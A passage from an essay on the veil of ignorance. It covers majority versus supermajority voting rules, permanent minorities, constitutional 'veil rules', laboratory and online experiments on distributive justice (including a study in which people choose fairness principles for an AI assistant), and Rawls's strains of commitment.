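**½ × Pr(at least *s* − 1 of the others want the change) + ½ × Pr(at most *s* − 1 of the others want it).**

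According to the theorem, this chance is highest under simple majority rule. If *n* is even, a rule that lets exactly half the voters pass a change does equally well.

With three voters, the other two both want the change with probability 1/4, both oppose it with probability 1/4, and disagree with probability 1/2. Under majority rule, a voter who wants the change gets it if at least one of the others agrees with her, which has a probability of 3/4. A voter who opposes it also has a 3/4 chance of success. Her overall chance is

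½ × ¾ + ½ × ¾ = **¾**.

If the change needs unanimity, a voter who wants it succeeds only if both of the others want it too, which has a probability of 1/4. A voter who opposes it always succeeds, because she can veto it. Her overall chance is

½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = **⅝**.

The advantage of majority rule is smaller in large groups. With 101 voters, each voter has about a 54 per cent chance of getting her way under majority rule, compared with 50 per cent under unanimity.

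The theorem conflicts with Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion because Rae assumes that missing a wanted change is as bad as suffering an unwanted one. With three voters, majority rule gives each a 1/8 chance of suffering an unwanted change and a 1/8 chance of missing a wanted one. Unanimity reduces the first chance to zero but raises the second to 3/8. A voter should therefore prefer unanimity if an unwanted change would be more than twice as bad for her as missing a wanted one. This may be true of a vote to demolish her house but is unlikely for a vote on street lighting.

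Whether cautious people would also want a higher threshold depends on whether everyone is equally cautious. Suppose each of three voters has only a one in ten chance of wanting any given change. Each then gets her way 91 per cent of the time under majority rule and 90.1 per cent under unanimity. Each knows that the others rarely want changes either, so she gains little from a veto, and she loses when only she and one other voter want a change.

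### When people vote in blocs

Real voters' wishes are often not independent, because members of the same class, religion or region tend to want the same things. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's voters belong to one bloc and 40 per cent to another. Members of the same bloc always agree, and each bloc is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the other bloc wants. The two blocs therefore agree on half of all issues.

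Under majority rule, members of the larger bloc get their way on every issue, while members of the smaller bloc get their way only when the blocs agree. Their success rates are 1 and 0.5, and the average across all voters is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

An alternative rule draws a voter at random for each issue and lets her decide it. When the blocs disagree, the larger bloc wins 60 per cent of the time and the smaller 40 per cent. The success rates are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for the larger bloc and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 for the smaller, and the average across all voters is 0.76.

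A party who does not know which bloc she will be in has to choose between a higher average and a better worst position. If she maximises expected utility, she chooses majority rule. If she follows maximin, she chooses the random draw. If she uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², she values majority rule at 0.68 and the random draw at about 0.74, so she chooses the draw too. These choices are for a long series of votes, over which people's results will roughly match the success rates. On a single vote, the worst outcome under either procedure is losing, so maximin would not favour either one.

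The result also depends on what else is on the list:

| Procedure | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Randomly drawn voter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Two-thirds needed for change | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Coin toss unless two-thirds agree | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A party who follows maximin now rejects the random draw, because the last two procedures give the smaller bloc a success rate of 0.75. But the two-thirds requirement protects the smaller bloc only if the status quo suits it as often as it suits the larger one. Suppose the smaller bloc has inherited laws that treat it badly and wants nine out of every ten proposed changes, while the larger bloc still wants half. The two-thirds requirement then gives the smaller bloc a success rate of 0.55 and the larger one 0.95, while the coin toss still gives each 0.75. A supermajority requirement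 therefore protects whichever group likes the existing laws, which may be the larger one.

Majority rule still has the highest average success rate when people's wishes are correlated, because siding with the majority on any issue satisfies more people than siding with the minority. In Rae's model, everyone has the same success rate, so whatever raises the average helps everyone. But in a country with two blocs, success rates differ greatly between people, which the average does not show.

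### When some voters care more

The parties might also want to know how much each vote matters to people. In the country with two blocs, majority rule gives the larger bloc 0.2 more than the random draw does, and the smaller bloc 0.2 less. The larger bloc has one and a half times as many members, so the gains outweigh the losses if everyone cares equally. But if each decision matters more than one and a half times as much to members of the smaller bloc, a party who maximises expected utility will choose the random draw too.

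If a voting rule asked voters how much they care and gave extra weight to those who care most, voters would exaggerate. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that a procedure that treats all voters alike and never gives any of them a reason to misreport what she wants can depend only on how many people want each option.

This makes it hard to help a minority that cares more. Suppose two people mildly oppose a proposal and would each lose 1 if it passed, while a third would gain 3. It would be better overall if the third person won, but if a procedure let the smaller side win, people would vote against what they wanted. Schmitz and Tröger find that the best procedure in cases like this may be to toss a coin unless all three agree. Everyone would prefer this to majority rule before learning which side they were on. Schmitz and Tröger also find that majority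 rule is best when strong feelings on one side make it more likely that others feel the same way. So the case for majority rule behind a veil depends on how feelings vary within a society, which a thick veil would hide.

People may stop agreeing on a procedure once they know how they feel about the issue, even if they don't know how others feel. Schmitz and Tröger consider three voters whose wishes depend on a common cause, such as whether there is a military threat. Someone with a strong wish expects the others to share it, so she is happy with majority rule. Someone with a weak wish may fear that both others are against her and so prefer to toss a coin unless all three agree. In their model, this disagreement arises once the chance that all three want the same thing exceeds one half.

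### Voting on the voting rule

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) asks which voting rules would last if people could vote to replace them. In the model, voters know how likely they are to want changes, but not what they will want on any particular issue. A rule is self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it. People might first choose a rule behind a veil of ignorance, but Barbera and Jackson note that only a self-stable rule would then survive.

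Majority rule is self-stable if everyone is equally likely to want changes, but it may not be if people differ. In one of their examples, six of ten voters are reformers, who each have a 99 per cent chance of wanting any given change, and four are conservatives, who each have a 1 per cent chance. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers. Each reformer then has a nearly two-thirds chance of being one of them, so she would like four votes to be enough. She would not want three to be enough, because her chance of being one of three supporters is slightly below one half. By similar reasoning, the conservatives would like a change to need eight votes.

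Under majority rule, a change needs six votes, so the six reformers can lower the threshold to four. The four conservatives then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers can no longer lower it. The only self-stable thresholds in this group are seven and eight.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom want a threshold of two votes, while one wants three and one wants four. At a threshold of four, the four voters who want a lower one can reduce it to three. At a threshold of three, the three voters who want a lower one can reduce it to two. At a threshold of two, the other two voters can raise it back to three. All five would vote to abandon a threshold of one or five.

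Many constitutions avoid this by making amendments harder to pass than ordinary laws. In California, school bonds used to need a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent voted to lower it to 55 per cent, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule. Even a two-thirds requirement for amendments does not always prevent such changes. If eleven of sixteen voters are reformers like those in the earlier example, they have enough votes to replace majority rule with a lower threshold.

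In this model, majority rule for ordinary laws combined with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. Majority rule gives the highest total success rate, so no other threshold can be better for everyone, and anyone who would lose from a change can veto it. But self-stability is not a reason to think a constitution is fair, and Barbera and Jackson do not claim otherwise. In the country with two blocs, this combination would let any member of the larger bloc veto every attempt to give the smaller bloc a greater share of power.

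### Lifting the veil in stages

Rawls calls the gradual lifting of his veil the four-stage sequence. As Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice as Fairness* explains, it works as follows:

1. The parties choose the principles of justice behind the full veil.
2. They learn about their society's political and economic circumstances, and write a constitution consistent with the principles.
3. They agree on laws and policies within that constitution.
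4. With all the facts available, they apply the laws to particular cases.

At the second stage, delegates from the country with two blocs would know that the blocs existed and how large they were, but not which one they belonged to. A party needs to know this much to compare the success rates of different voting rules. Buchanan and Tullock's real citizens would also know which bloc they were in, so they might not choose impartially.

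Rawls has the delegates look for the constitution most likely to produce just laws, rather than just the voting rule that gives them the best chance of getting their way. Even the best constitution will sometimes produce the wrong result, as a criminal trial does. The delegates would consider it a failure when a majority gets the discriminatory law it wants, although Rae's calculation counts this as a success. They might prevent any majority from overriding certain rights.

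This is a better way to think about basic liberties than counting how often people get their way, but it helps less where reasonable people disagree about which laws are just. If one bloc thinks justice requires public funding for religious schools and the other thinks justice forbids it, the delegates cannot rank voting rules by how often they produce the right answer without taking a side. They then have to use something like each bloc's chance of success, and must again choose between a high average and a better worst position.

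### Uncertainty written into constitutions

Real constitutions cannot make people forget who they are, but they can make it harder for them to know who will benefit from a decision. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls provisions that do this veil rules. Everyday examples include marking exams without names on them and having musicians audition behind a screen. He identifies four tactics that the United States Constitution uses, or that writers have found in it:

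- **Prospectivity.** Legislators may not make past conduct a crime. They would otherwise know exactly whom they were punishing, whereas anyone might break a future law, including their friends.
- **Generality.** Legislators may not punish named people without a trial. A law that threatens only future thieves called Vermeule applies to the future, but it puts nobody else at risk.
- **Durability.** If a decision will last, the people who make it have to consider that it may one day be used against them. Judges who protect a left-wing speaker now may have to protect a right-wing one later.
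- **Delay.** Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who expects to lose her seat would gain from an immediate rise, but probably not from a delayed one.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument relies mainly on the durability of rules, and Vermeule doubts that durability works well. People care more about the near future and can predict it better, so they may take a certain gain now and ignore an uncertain loss later. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason argued that the rich should protect the rights of the poor because their own descendants would soon be spread through the lowest classes. But delegates from large and small states often pursued their states' immediate interests and had to bargain. Later officials can also reinterpret or overturn a decision, which gives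 the people making it less reason to be moderate.

Delay deals with the first of these problems by removing the immediate gain. A legislature could, for example, make changes to its voting rules take effect only after twenty years, when no party could be sure of being in power. But Vermeule points out that veil rules deprive officials of information they may need, and that officials who cannot expect to gain from a decision may do less. A country that discovered a serious fault in its electoral system would have to wait twenty years to correct it.

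This kind of uncertainty also depends on people's positions changing. Mason's argument has some force for rich and poor families, whose fortunes rise and fall. The argument gave the delegates no reason to protect enslaved people, because they did not expect to be enslaved, and the Constitution they wrote stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808. A twenty-year delay would also not hide who will benefit if people inherit membership of a bloc and the larger bloc will still be larger.

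### Is the procedure legitimate to a permanent minority?

Buchanan and Tullock accept that their theory has little relevance to a society with a sharp racial, religious or class division that makes coalitions predictable. A dominant group in such a society would have no economic reason to give the others an equal part in government. They play down the problem by saying that some movement between groups is enough to prevent permanent coalitions, and that without it people do not really form a "society". This protects the theory, but it does not help a minority already living under such a government decide whether to obey it.

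Majority rule gives each member of the smaller bloc a success rate of 0.5. The larger bloc decides every issue and happens to agree with her half the time, so she would do just as well without a vote. In a society where coalitions shift, someone who loses a vote can expect to win others, which gives her a reason to accept the result. A member of a permanent minority has no such expectation. She may still have reasons to comply, such as avoiding violence or keeping public services running, but she would have the same reasons under a fairly benevolent dictator.

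Defenders of majority rule can tell the minority that someone behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know her bloc, would have chosen majority rule. But if she chose it to maximise expected utility, they are in effect telling the minority that other people's gains outweigh its losses. A cautious person would have chosen a procedure more favourable to the smaller bloc, and that choice is easier to justify to the bloc's members. The veil does not determine how cautious the choosers should be, so defenders cannot show the minority that majority rule is fair to it by appealing to the veil alone.

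In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to comply with unjust laws, provided the injustice is not too great. One of his conditions is that the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups over time. He therefore thought the duty doubtful for permanent minorities that had suffered injustice for many years. This makes a voting rule's authority depend on how it has treated people over time as well as on who would have chosen it. If two countries adopted the same constitution for the same reasons, it could still have authority over everyone in one country but not over a long-mistreated minority in the other.

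His condition concerns injustice, however, and a minority can lose every vote without suffering serious injustice. Suppose the larger bloc respects everyone's rights but always chooses its own language for public broadcasts, its own holidays and its own heroes for the statues. Each decision may be acceptable, since a country can have only a limited number of holidays. The minority's complaint is about the whole series, in which its preferences never count. A random draw or a coin toss would meet this complaint, and so would a rule that gave the smaller bloc four of every ten choices.

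Sometimes the best solution is for each bloc to decide separately. If each ran its own schools, both could get their way on every school question, which is impossible when one decision has to cover everyone. This works only if the decision can be divided, and it may leave a smaller minority inside each bloc's territory. The outcome also depends on where the boundaries are. People who make up 40 per cent of a country may be 80 per cent of one province, so they would be a permanent minority in national votes but a permanent majority in provincial ones. Parties who choose a voting rule for a fixed group have not decided whether its members should be voting together.

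That question matters most to a minority whose territory another country annexed. A fairer voting rule would give its members more influence, and parties who might belong to the minority would have good reason to choose it. But if Simmons is right that legitimacy depends on the actual history between a state and its subjects, the annexed people could accept that the rule was fair and still deny that the state had any right to apply it to them.

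## What do people choose in experiments that hide their position?

Rawls and Harsanyi reasoned about what the parties would choose and reached different answers. Since the 1980s, researchers have also run experiments that hide people's positions from them and record what they choose. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions about people in conditions close to his original position: that they would reach unanimous agreement, and that they would choose the difference principle.

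In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report 98 experiments of this kind from the United States, Canada and Poland. They thought philosophers had failed to settle what is fair partly because one person thinking alone cannot foresee how a varied group would balance its members' concerns.

### Dividing income before drawing a class

Each group consisted of five students, who read about four principles for distributing income:

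- Maximise the floor, meaning the lowest income. This represented Rawls's difference principle.
- Maximise the average income. This represented Harsanyi's view.
- Maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a floor, which the group sets.
- Maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The group sets the limit.

A sample problem offered four distributions of yearly household income. The class sizes in this table come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents in the students' places, and the averages follow from them:

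| Income class | Share of people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

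Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the floor selects distribution 4. A guaranteed floor of $13,000 rules out distribution 1 and selects distribution 3, which has the highest average of the rest. A limit of $15,000 on the gap selects distribution 2.

In the basic version, each student passed a test on the principles and then made four practice choices. After each choice, the student drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student an income class, and the student earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. It also listed what the student would have earned under the other principles. On one slip for the lowest class, the payments were $1.30 for maximising the floor, $1.00 for a guaranteed floor of $10,000, and 60 cents for maximising the average.

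The group then had to choose one principle by unanimous secret ballot, after a discussion that lasted about 25 minutes on average. The chosen principle would pick a distribution from a set the students had not seen, and each student would get a random place in it. If they failed to agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78 per cent) chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups (12 per cent) chose to maximise the average alone, and only one (1 per cent) chose to maximise the floor. The other seven chose principles such as a limit on the gap. These totals include versions of the experiment designed to make students worry more about doing badly. In some, the practice problems had lower floors and higher ceilings. In others, each student started with a $40 credit and the group chose how to distribute losses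 from it.

All but seven of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision reached one. Those seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock.

The students said they did not want anyone to starve, but they worried that a high floor would discourage work, and many disliked any cap on what they might earn. One liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty."

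Groups that agreed on this principle could still have wanted quite different societies, because a floor can be high or low. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, but about $19,700 in Warsaw. A floor of $11,000 rules out none of the distributions in the table above, so it selects distribution 1, as Harsanyi's principle does. A floor of $14,500 selects distribution 4, as Rawls's principle does.

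The results count against Rawls's prediction, but they are a weaker test of his argument for maximin, because that argument relied partly on the danger of intolerable outcomes such as serfdom, and these students risked only a smaller payment. Rawls later accepted a principle like the students' favourite as part of a reasonable liberal view, in an introduction to *Political Liberalism* (quoted on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, 2014).

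### Imagining oneself on the tracks

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether imagining a veil changes people's later moral judgements. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and registered their plans for four of them in advance.

One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a sixth person into its path. One group of participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, which gave them a five in six chance of living if someone pushed the sixth person and a one in six chance otherwise. They said what they would want out of pure self-interest, then judged the ordinary dilemma. They were more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that judged only the ordinary dilemma.

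The exercise also affected a decision about real money. As Marketplace (2020) describes it, participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in the United States. The veil group first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians and a one-in-three chance of being the American. More of them gave to the Indian charity than did participants who skipped the exercise.

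To test whether any exercise in calculating odds and imagining being someone else would have had this effect, the researchers gave 735 participants a case in which a self-driving car can save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which gives each of the ten people equal weight. A comparison group did the same exercise with a nine in ten chance. Afterwards, the veil group was more willing to approve of a car that swerves. This comparison alone does not rule out that people were repeating their first answer, but Huang and colleagues conclude from all their controls together that such anchoring does not explain the effect.

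During the pandemic, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a problem hospitals feared they would face. A doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being either patient. All participants then said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger one.

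In the first study, which analysed 414 people, 66 per cent of the veil group and 53 per cent of the control group said that it was. In the second, which analysed 1,256, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The second study was large enough to compare age groups:

| Age | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, older people were half as likely as younger people to accept a policy that would harm older people. After it, the difference disappeared. The evidence on older people is limited because the veil group included only 37 of them. The exercise was also hard to follow. The researchers excluded 45 per cent of the veil group for failing a comprehension check, compared with 13 per cent of the control group. If we include those who failed, the veil still raises approval among older people substantially,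 from 33 to 55 per cent.

The second study also shows that people can distinguish what they would want behind the veil from what they think is right. During the exercise, 77 per cent of the veil group wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61 per cent later called this acceptable. So at least a fifth of those who wanted it did not later call it acceptable.

Both papers describe the favoured choices as utilitarian, but these dilemmas cannot show whether Harsanyi predicted people's behaviour better than Rawls. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death whichever choice is made, so maximin doesn't rank either choice above the other. In the ventilator case, if we count whole lives, the worst outcome is dying at 25 if the older patient gets the ventilator and dying at 65 if the younger one does. Maximin therefore supports giving it to the younger patient, as utilitarianism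 does.

*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) gave 239 Italians a case in which the two rules conflict. A self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians. One manoeuvre gives each pedestrian a 99 per cent chance of survival and the passenger 1 per cent. Another spreads the risk, so that nobody's chance is below 38 per cent. A third favours the passenger and one of the pedestrians. Participants first saw the chances without learning which belonged to the passenger, and 64 per cent chose the first manoeuvre while 33 per cent spread the risk. When they saw who had which chance, but still did not know their own role, 52 per cent chose the first manoeuvre and 42 per cent spread the risk.

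The researchers had expected the opposite, because they treated the first condition as Rawls's thick veil and the second as Harsanyi's thin one. But neither condition hid anyone's aims, so neither was a thick veil in Rawls's sense. All participants also saw the two conditions in the same order, which may have affected the result. Once participants learned their roles, 72 per cent of the pedestrians chose the manoeuvre that saved all three pedestrians, but only 28 per cent of the passengers did.

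### An AI assistant that harvests trees

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, studied whether the veil could help select principles for AI systems. Participants in five online studies had to choose between helping the worst off and maximising the total. The researchers recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from 2,101 of them.

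Each participant joined a group of four in which each member harvested trees from a separate field. Some fields had many trees and others few. Participants expected a bonus for each tree harvested in their own field, including those an AI assistant harvested there. The other three members were bots, but only participants in the fourth study knew this beforehand.

The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under the first, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Under the second, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richer fields. The veil group chose before learning which field they would have, while the control group already knew theirs.

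The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who do not. If half the control group chose to help the worst off, for example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of the veil group did. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Study | Recruited | Design | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
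|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described the harvest in words and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Repeated study 1 with more people | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested in a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Called the principles "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The veil clearly made people more likely to help the worst off in the basic task. The second and third studies give the best estimate of the effect's size, because they were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The fifth study is too small to show that the veil had no effect there, but it suggests that the wording mattered. Its participants still saw charts of what each principle would do, but they no longer read that one principle helped "the players who are most disadvantaged", a phrase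 that might remind people of fairness.

After the harvest, participants learned that they had a new field, chosen at random, and said which principle they would want in another round. Some would now lose by repeating their first choice. In the first three studies, people in this group who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choice than those who had not, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. In the fourth and fifth studies, there was no significant difference in this group.

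In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off but now had a rich field, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the total but now had a poor field, 29 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 33 per cent of the control group. So the veil did not make people more likely to keep their choice regardless of what it was.

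The difference may not show that the veil created a commitment to helping the worst off. The control group in this comparison knew they were in poor fields when they chose the principle that helped poor fields. Many were presumably following their interests, and did so again when their interests changed. People behind the veil could not choose on that basis, so more of those who chose to help the worst off may have already cared about doing so. The additional round was also imaginary, and participants lost nothing by keeping their choice.

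### Is it caution or fairness?

The parties in Rawls's and Harsanyi's theories protect only their own interests, so they help the worst off only as insurance. Weidinger and colleagues used a questionnaire on attitudes to risk and politics to test whether this was also true of their participants. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of how well a model fits. Placement on a liberal–conservative scale accounted for 2.5 per cent, and placement on a left–right scale for 1 per cent. Mentioning fairness, equality or equitability when explaining the choice accounted for 51 per cent. One participant wrote that they "might as well make it more fair for everyone."

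This is good evidence that the choice did not simply reflect political allegiance. The comparison between risk and fairness is uneven, because a general questionnaire about risk only roughly predicts how someone will act in a particular game, whereas people's explanations were about the choice being predicted, and they gave them after making it. Someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally say that it was fair. In the fifth study, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, but were not significantly more likely to help the worst off.

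The fourth study is also hard to explain by fairness alone, because participants knew that nobody else would gain or lose. They may have wanted insurance, or they may have carried over a habit of fairness from ordinary life. But insurance is not an obvious explanation either. The largest possible harvest bonus was £1.50, so a self-interested person with an equal chance of each field had little reason to give up expected winnings to avoid risk.

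Other experiments have found a closer link between caution and fairness. As *Economics of the community mechanism* reports, Kameda and colleagues had people distribute money among three others and also choose a lottery for themselves. People who gave priority to the worst-off recipient also tended to choose lotteries with a better worst prize. Many considered the worst case without being told to imagine a veil. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. Caution and fairness both seem to motivate people, so we cannot tell from a choice to help the worst off which motive produced it.

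*Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021) found a similar problem in online survey experiments. Ordinary people supported the difference principle, but their reasoning matched neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's. If so, majority support for the principle would not show that Rawls's argument had persuaded anyone.

### Why the studies reach different principles

Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted a guaranteed floor with a maximised average, but the harvesting studies did not offer that option. Suppose a student wants a floor of $13,000 and would choose distribution 3 from the table of incomes. If she can choose only between distributions 1 and 4, she has to take 4, because 1 leaves the poorest with $12,000. A researcher would record her as agreeing with Rawls. Another student who wants a floor of $12,000 would take 1 and be recorded as agreeing with Harsanyi, although their preferred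 floors differ by only $1,000. The harvesting studies' majority for helping the worst off is therefore compatible with the earlier studies' near-total rejection of the difference principle. Weidinger and colleagues themselves suggest testing mixed principles, such as a floor with a maximised average.

The studies also described people's chances differently. Students in the group discussions did not know what distributions were available, so they could not calculate an expected income. In the footbridge case, participants saw exact odds that gave every person equal weight, and could do the calculation in a few seconds. This probably encourages people to maximise the expected outcome, since the exercise already supplies the equal odds that Harsanyi's rule requires.

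Huang and her co-authors gave participants a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. Bruno and colleagues report the criticism that such uneven odds gave people a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. But these odds follow from an equal chance of being any of the ten people, so the objection is to counting people rather than roles. Bruno and colleagues gave participants "even odds" of being the passenger or one of the three pedestrians, which could be read either way. If a participant is equally likely to be any of the four people, the manoeuvre that saves the pedestrians gives her a 74.5 per cent chance of surviving. If she has an even chance of being the passenger, it gives her only a 50 per cent chance, and the manoeuvre that favours the passenger is better for her, at about 66 per cent.

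Discussion may explain another part of the difference. Someone choosing alone between two principles can pick either one, but five people who have to agree need something that each can accept. A floor is easy to negotiate because they can raise or lower it. A student who wants to protect the poor and one who hopes to get rich can both support a floor of $10,000. This makes the students' agreement more like a real contract than the agreement of Rawls's identical parties, who have nothing to negotiate. The result may therefore reflect compromise as well as what each student thought was just.

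These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each explanation matters. To show that, an experiment would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by offering the harvesters a guaranteed minimum.

### What participants still know

An experimenter can hide which income class or field participants will get, but cannot make them forget their religion, upbringing or politics. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that their subjects "know who they are." One student expected to earn a lot by fifty and did not want an average income. Another, in a group whose pay depended on an unspecified task, felt confident of earning well in ordinary life but wanted some protection in case he was bad at the task.

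To test whether such differences explained the results, the researchers compared Polish and North American students, who differed in how they paid for university and in their attitudes to luck and minorities. Under the basic design, all 14 North American groups chose a guaranteed floor, as did nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement. This suggests that nationality had limited influence, but all the participants were university students. Weidinger and colleagues note that other veil experiments have given fairly stable results across cultures, but they recruited their own main samples in the United Kingdom and call for cross-cultural work on principles for AI.

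The ventilator study gives a clearer sign that people's own lives affect what they choose for an imagined life. Everyone in the veil group imagined the same even chance of being 25 or 65. Yet 83 per cent of participants under 31 wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of those aged 60 and over. The older participants may have been protecting their own interests despite the instructions, or they may have known something about the value of life after 65 that the younger ones did not. No experiment can produce a thick veil, which would hide such knowledge too.

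Reducing selfishness may also expose other disagreements. In an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, which UniDistance summarises, some participants stated their moral views behind a veil before acting. This made them less selfish but pushed their judgements of fairness further apart, because participants followed their own differing ideals more closely. The result fits Sen's example of the three children and the flute.

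Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that if most people favour a judgement behind the veil, this can be evidence for it, provided the veil is effective and robust. The ventilator study supports the idea that a veil can reduce bias. The results are harder to call robust, because renaming the principles "A" and "B" may be enough to remove the effect, and the most popular principle in one set of studies is missing from another. The evidence seems strongest for modest conclusions, such as that people who might be poor want some protection against poverty, but it does not show how much protection justice requires.

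These experiments provide even less evidence about procedures, since none of them asked people to choose a voting rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer required unanimity in most of their groups because Rawls did, and the students could not replace it. A similar experiment could ask people to choose between majority rule and a random draw before randomly assigning them to a larger or smaller bloc.

Unlike Rawls's parties, the students actually agreed. When five of them voted for a floor of $10,000, they settled how the experimenters should pay those five only, because all five had taken part. The next five students had to hold their own discussion.

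## Does the choice still bind once people learn who they are?

A student who voted for a guaranteed income floor and then drew a high income earned a little less than she might have, and had little reason to mind. Someone can lose far more under a rule for a whole society.

Suppose a river threatens 100 farms. An ordinary flood costs each farm £10,000. If the farmers open a sluice, the water destroys one farm, which costs its owner £200,000, and spares the other 99. A party with an equal chance of owning each farm expects to lose £10,000 if the sluice stays shut and £2,000 if it opens. If she cares only about her average loss, she chooses to open it. She then learns that she is Rosa, who owns the farm below the sluice that the water would destroy.

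*Ex ante*, the rule was a good bet for someone who might have been any of the 100 farmers. *Ex post*, Rosa loses £200,000. She can accept the party's arithmetic and still object, because she was never in that situation. The sluice was always above her farm, so she never had any prospect of losing less under this rule.

The 100 farmers could share the loss at £2,000 each, which would leave Rosa no worse off than her neighbours. But a party who looks only at her average loss has no reason to insist on sharing, because she expects to lose £2,000 either way. Rawls thought the parties would have a reason to insist on it.

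### Promises that people can keep

Rawls's parties know that their agreement is final and that they will have to live by it, so he concludes that they may not agree to anything they doubt they could honour. He calls the difficulty of honouring an agreement the "strains of commitment". A party agrees in bad faith if she accepts the unshared loss while planning to jam the sluice if she turns out to be Rosa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that being able to put up with the rule grudgingly is not enough. The parties are choosing for a society whose members know its principles, accept them and want to comply, so she must be able to endorse the rule from Rosa's position too.

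This gives Rawls an answer to Hampton, who denied that the parties make a contract. The parties cannot bargain, but people can make an agreement without bargaining, as they do when they marry or found a religious community. Each pledges to keep to shared principles on condition that the others do.

Rawls thinks the strains of commitment count heavily against utilitarianism. A utilitarian society may ask some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others, who are already better off, can have more, and few could do that without resentment. He argues that people grow attached to institutions that visibly serve their good and resent those that take advantage of them. Because the principles are public, the worse off would know why they had less, and knowing this would damage their self-respect, which Rawls calls "perhaps the most important primary good". His own two principles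 never sacrifice the worse off in this way, so he expects people who grow up under them to support them willingly. He calls this stability for the right reasons, as opposed to stability kept by force.

A utilitarian can reply that resentment is a harm like any other. If Rosa's anger would lead to sabotage, the party should include the damage in her calculation, and she may then prefer to share the loss. But Rawls holds that a party should not make an agreement she knows she could not keep, however small her chance of having to keep it. Utilitarians also answer that education could change what people find hard to bear, since believers have made great sacrifices for their religions for centuries. This is a fair point about what is possible, but Rawls's defenders ask why anyone should want to train people to accept lower prospects for the benefit of those who are better off.

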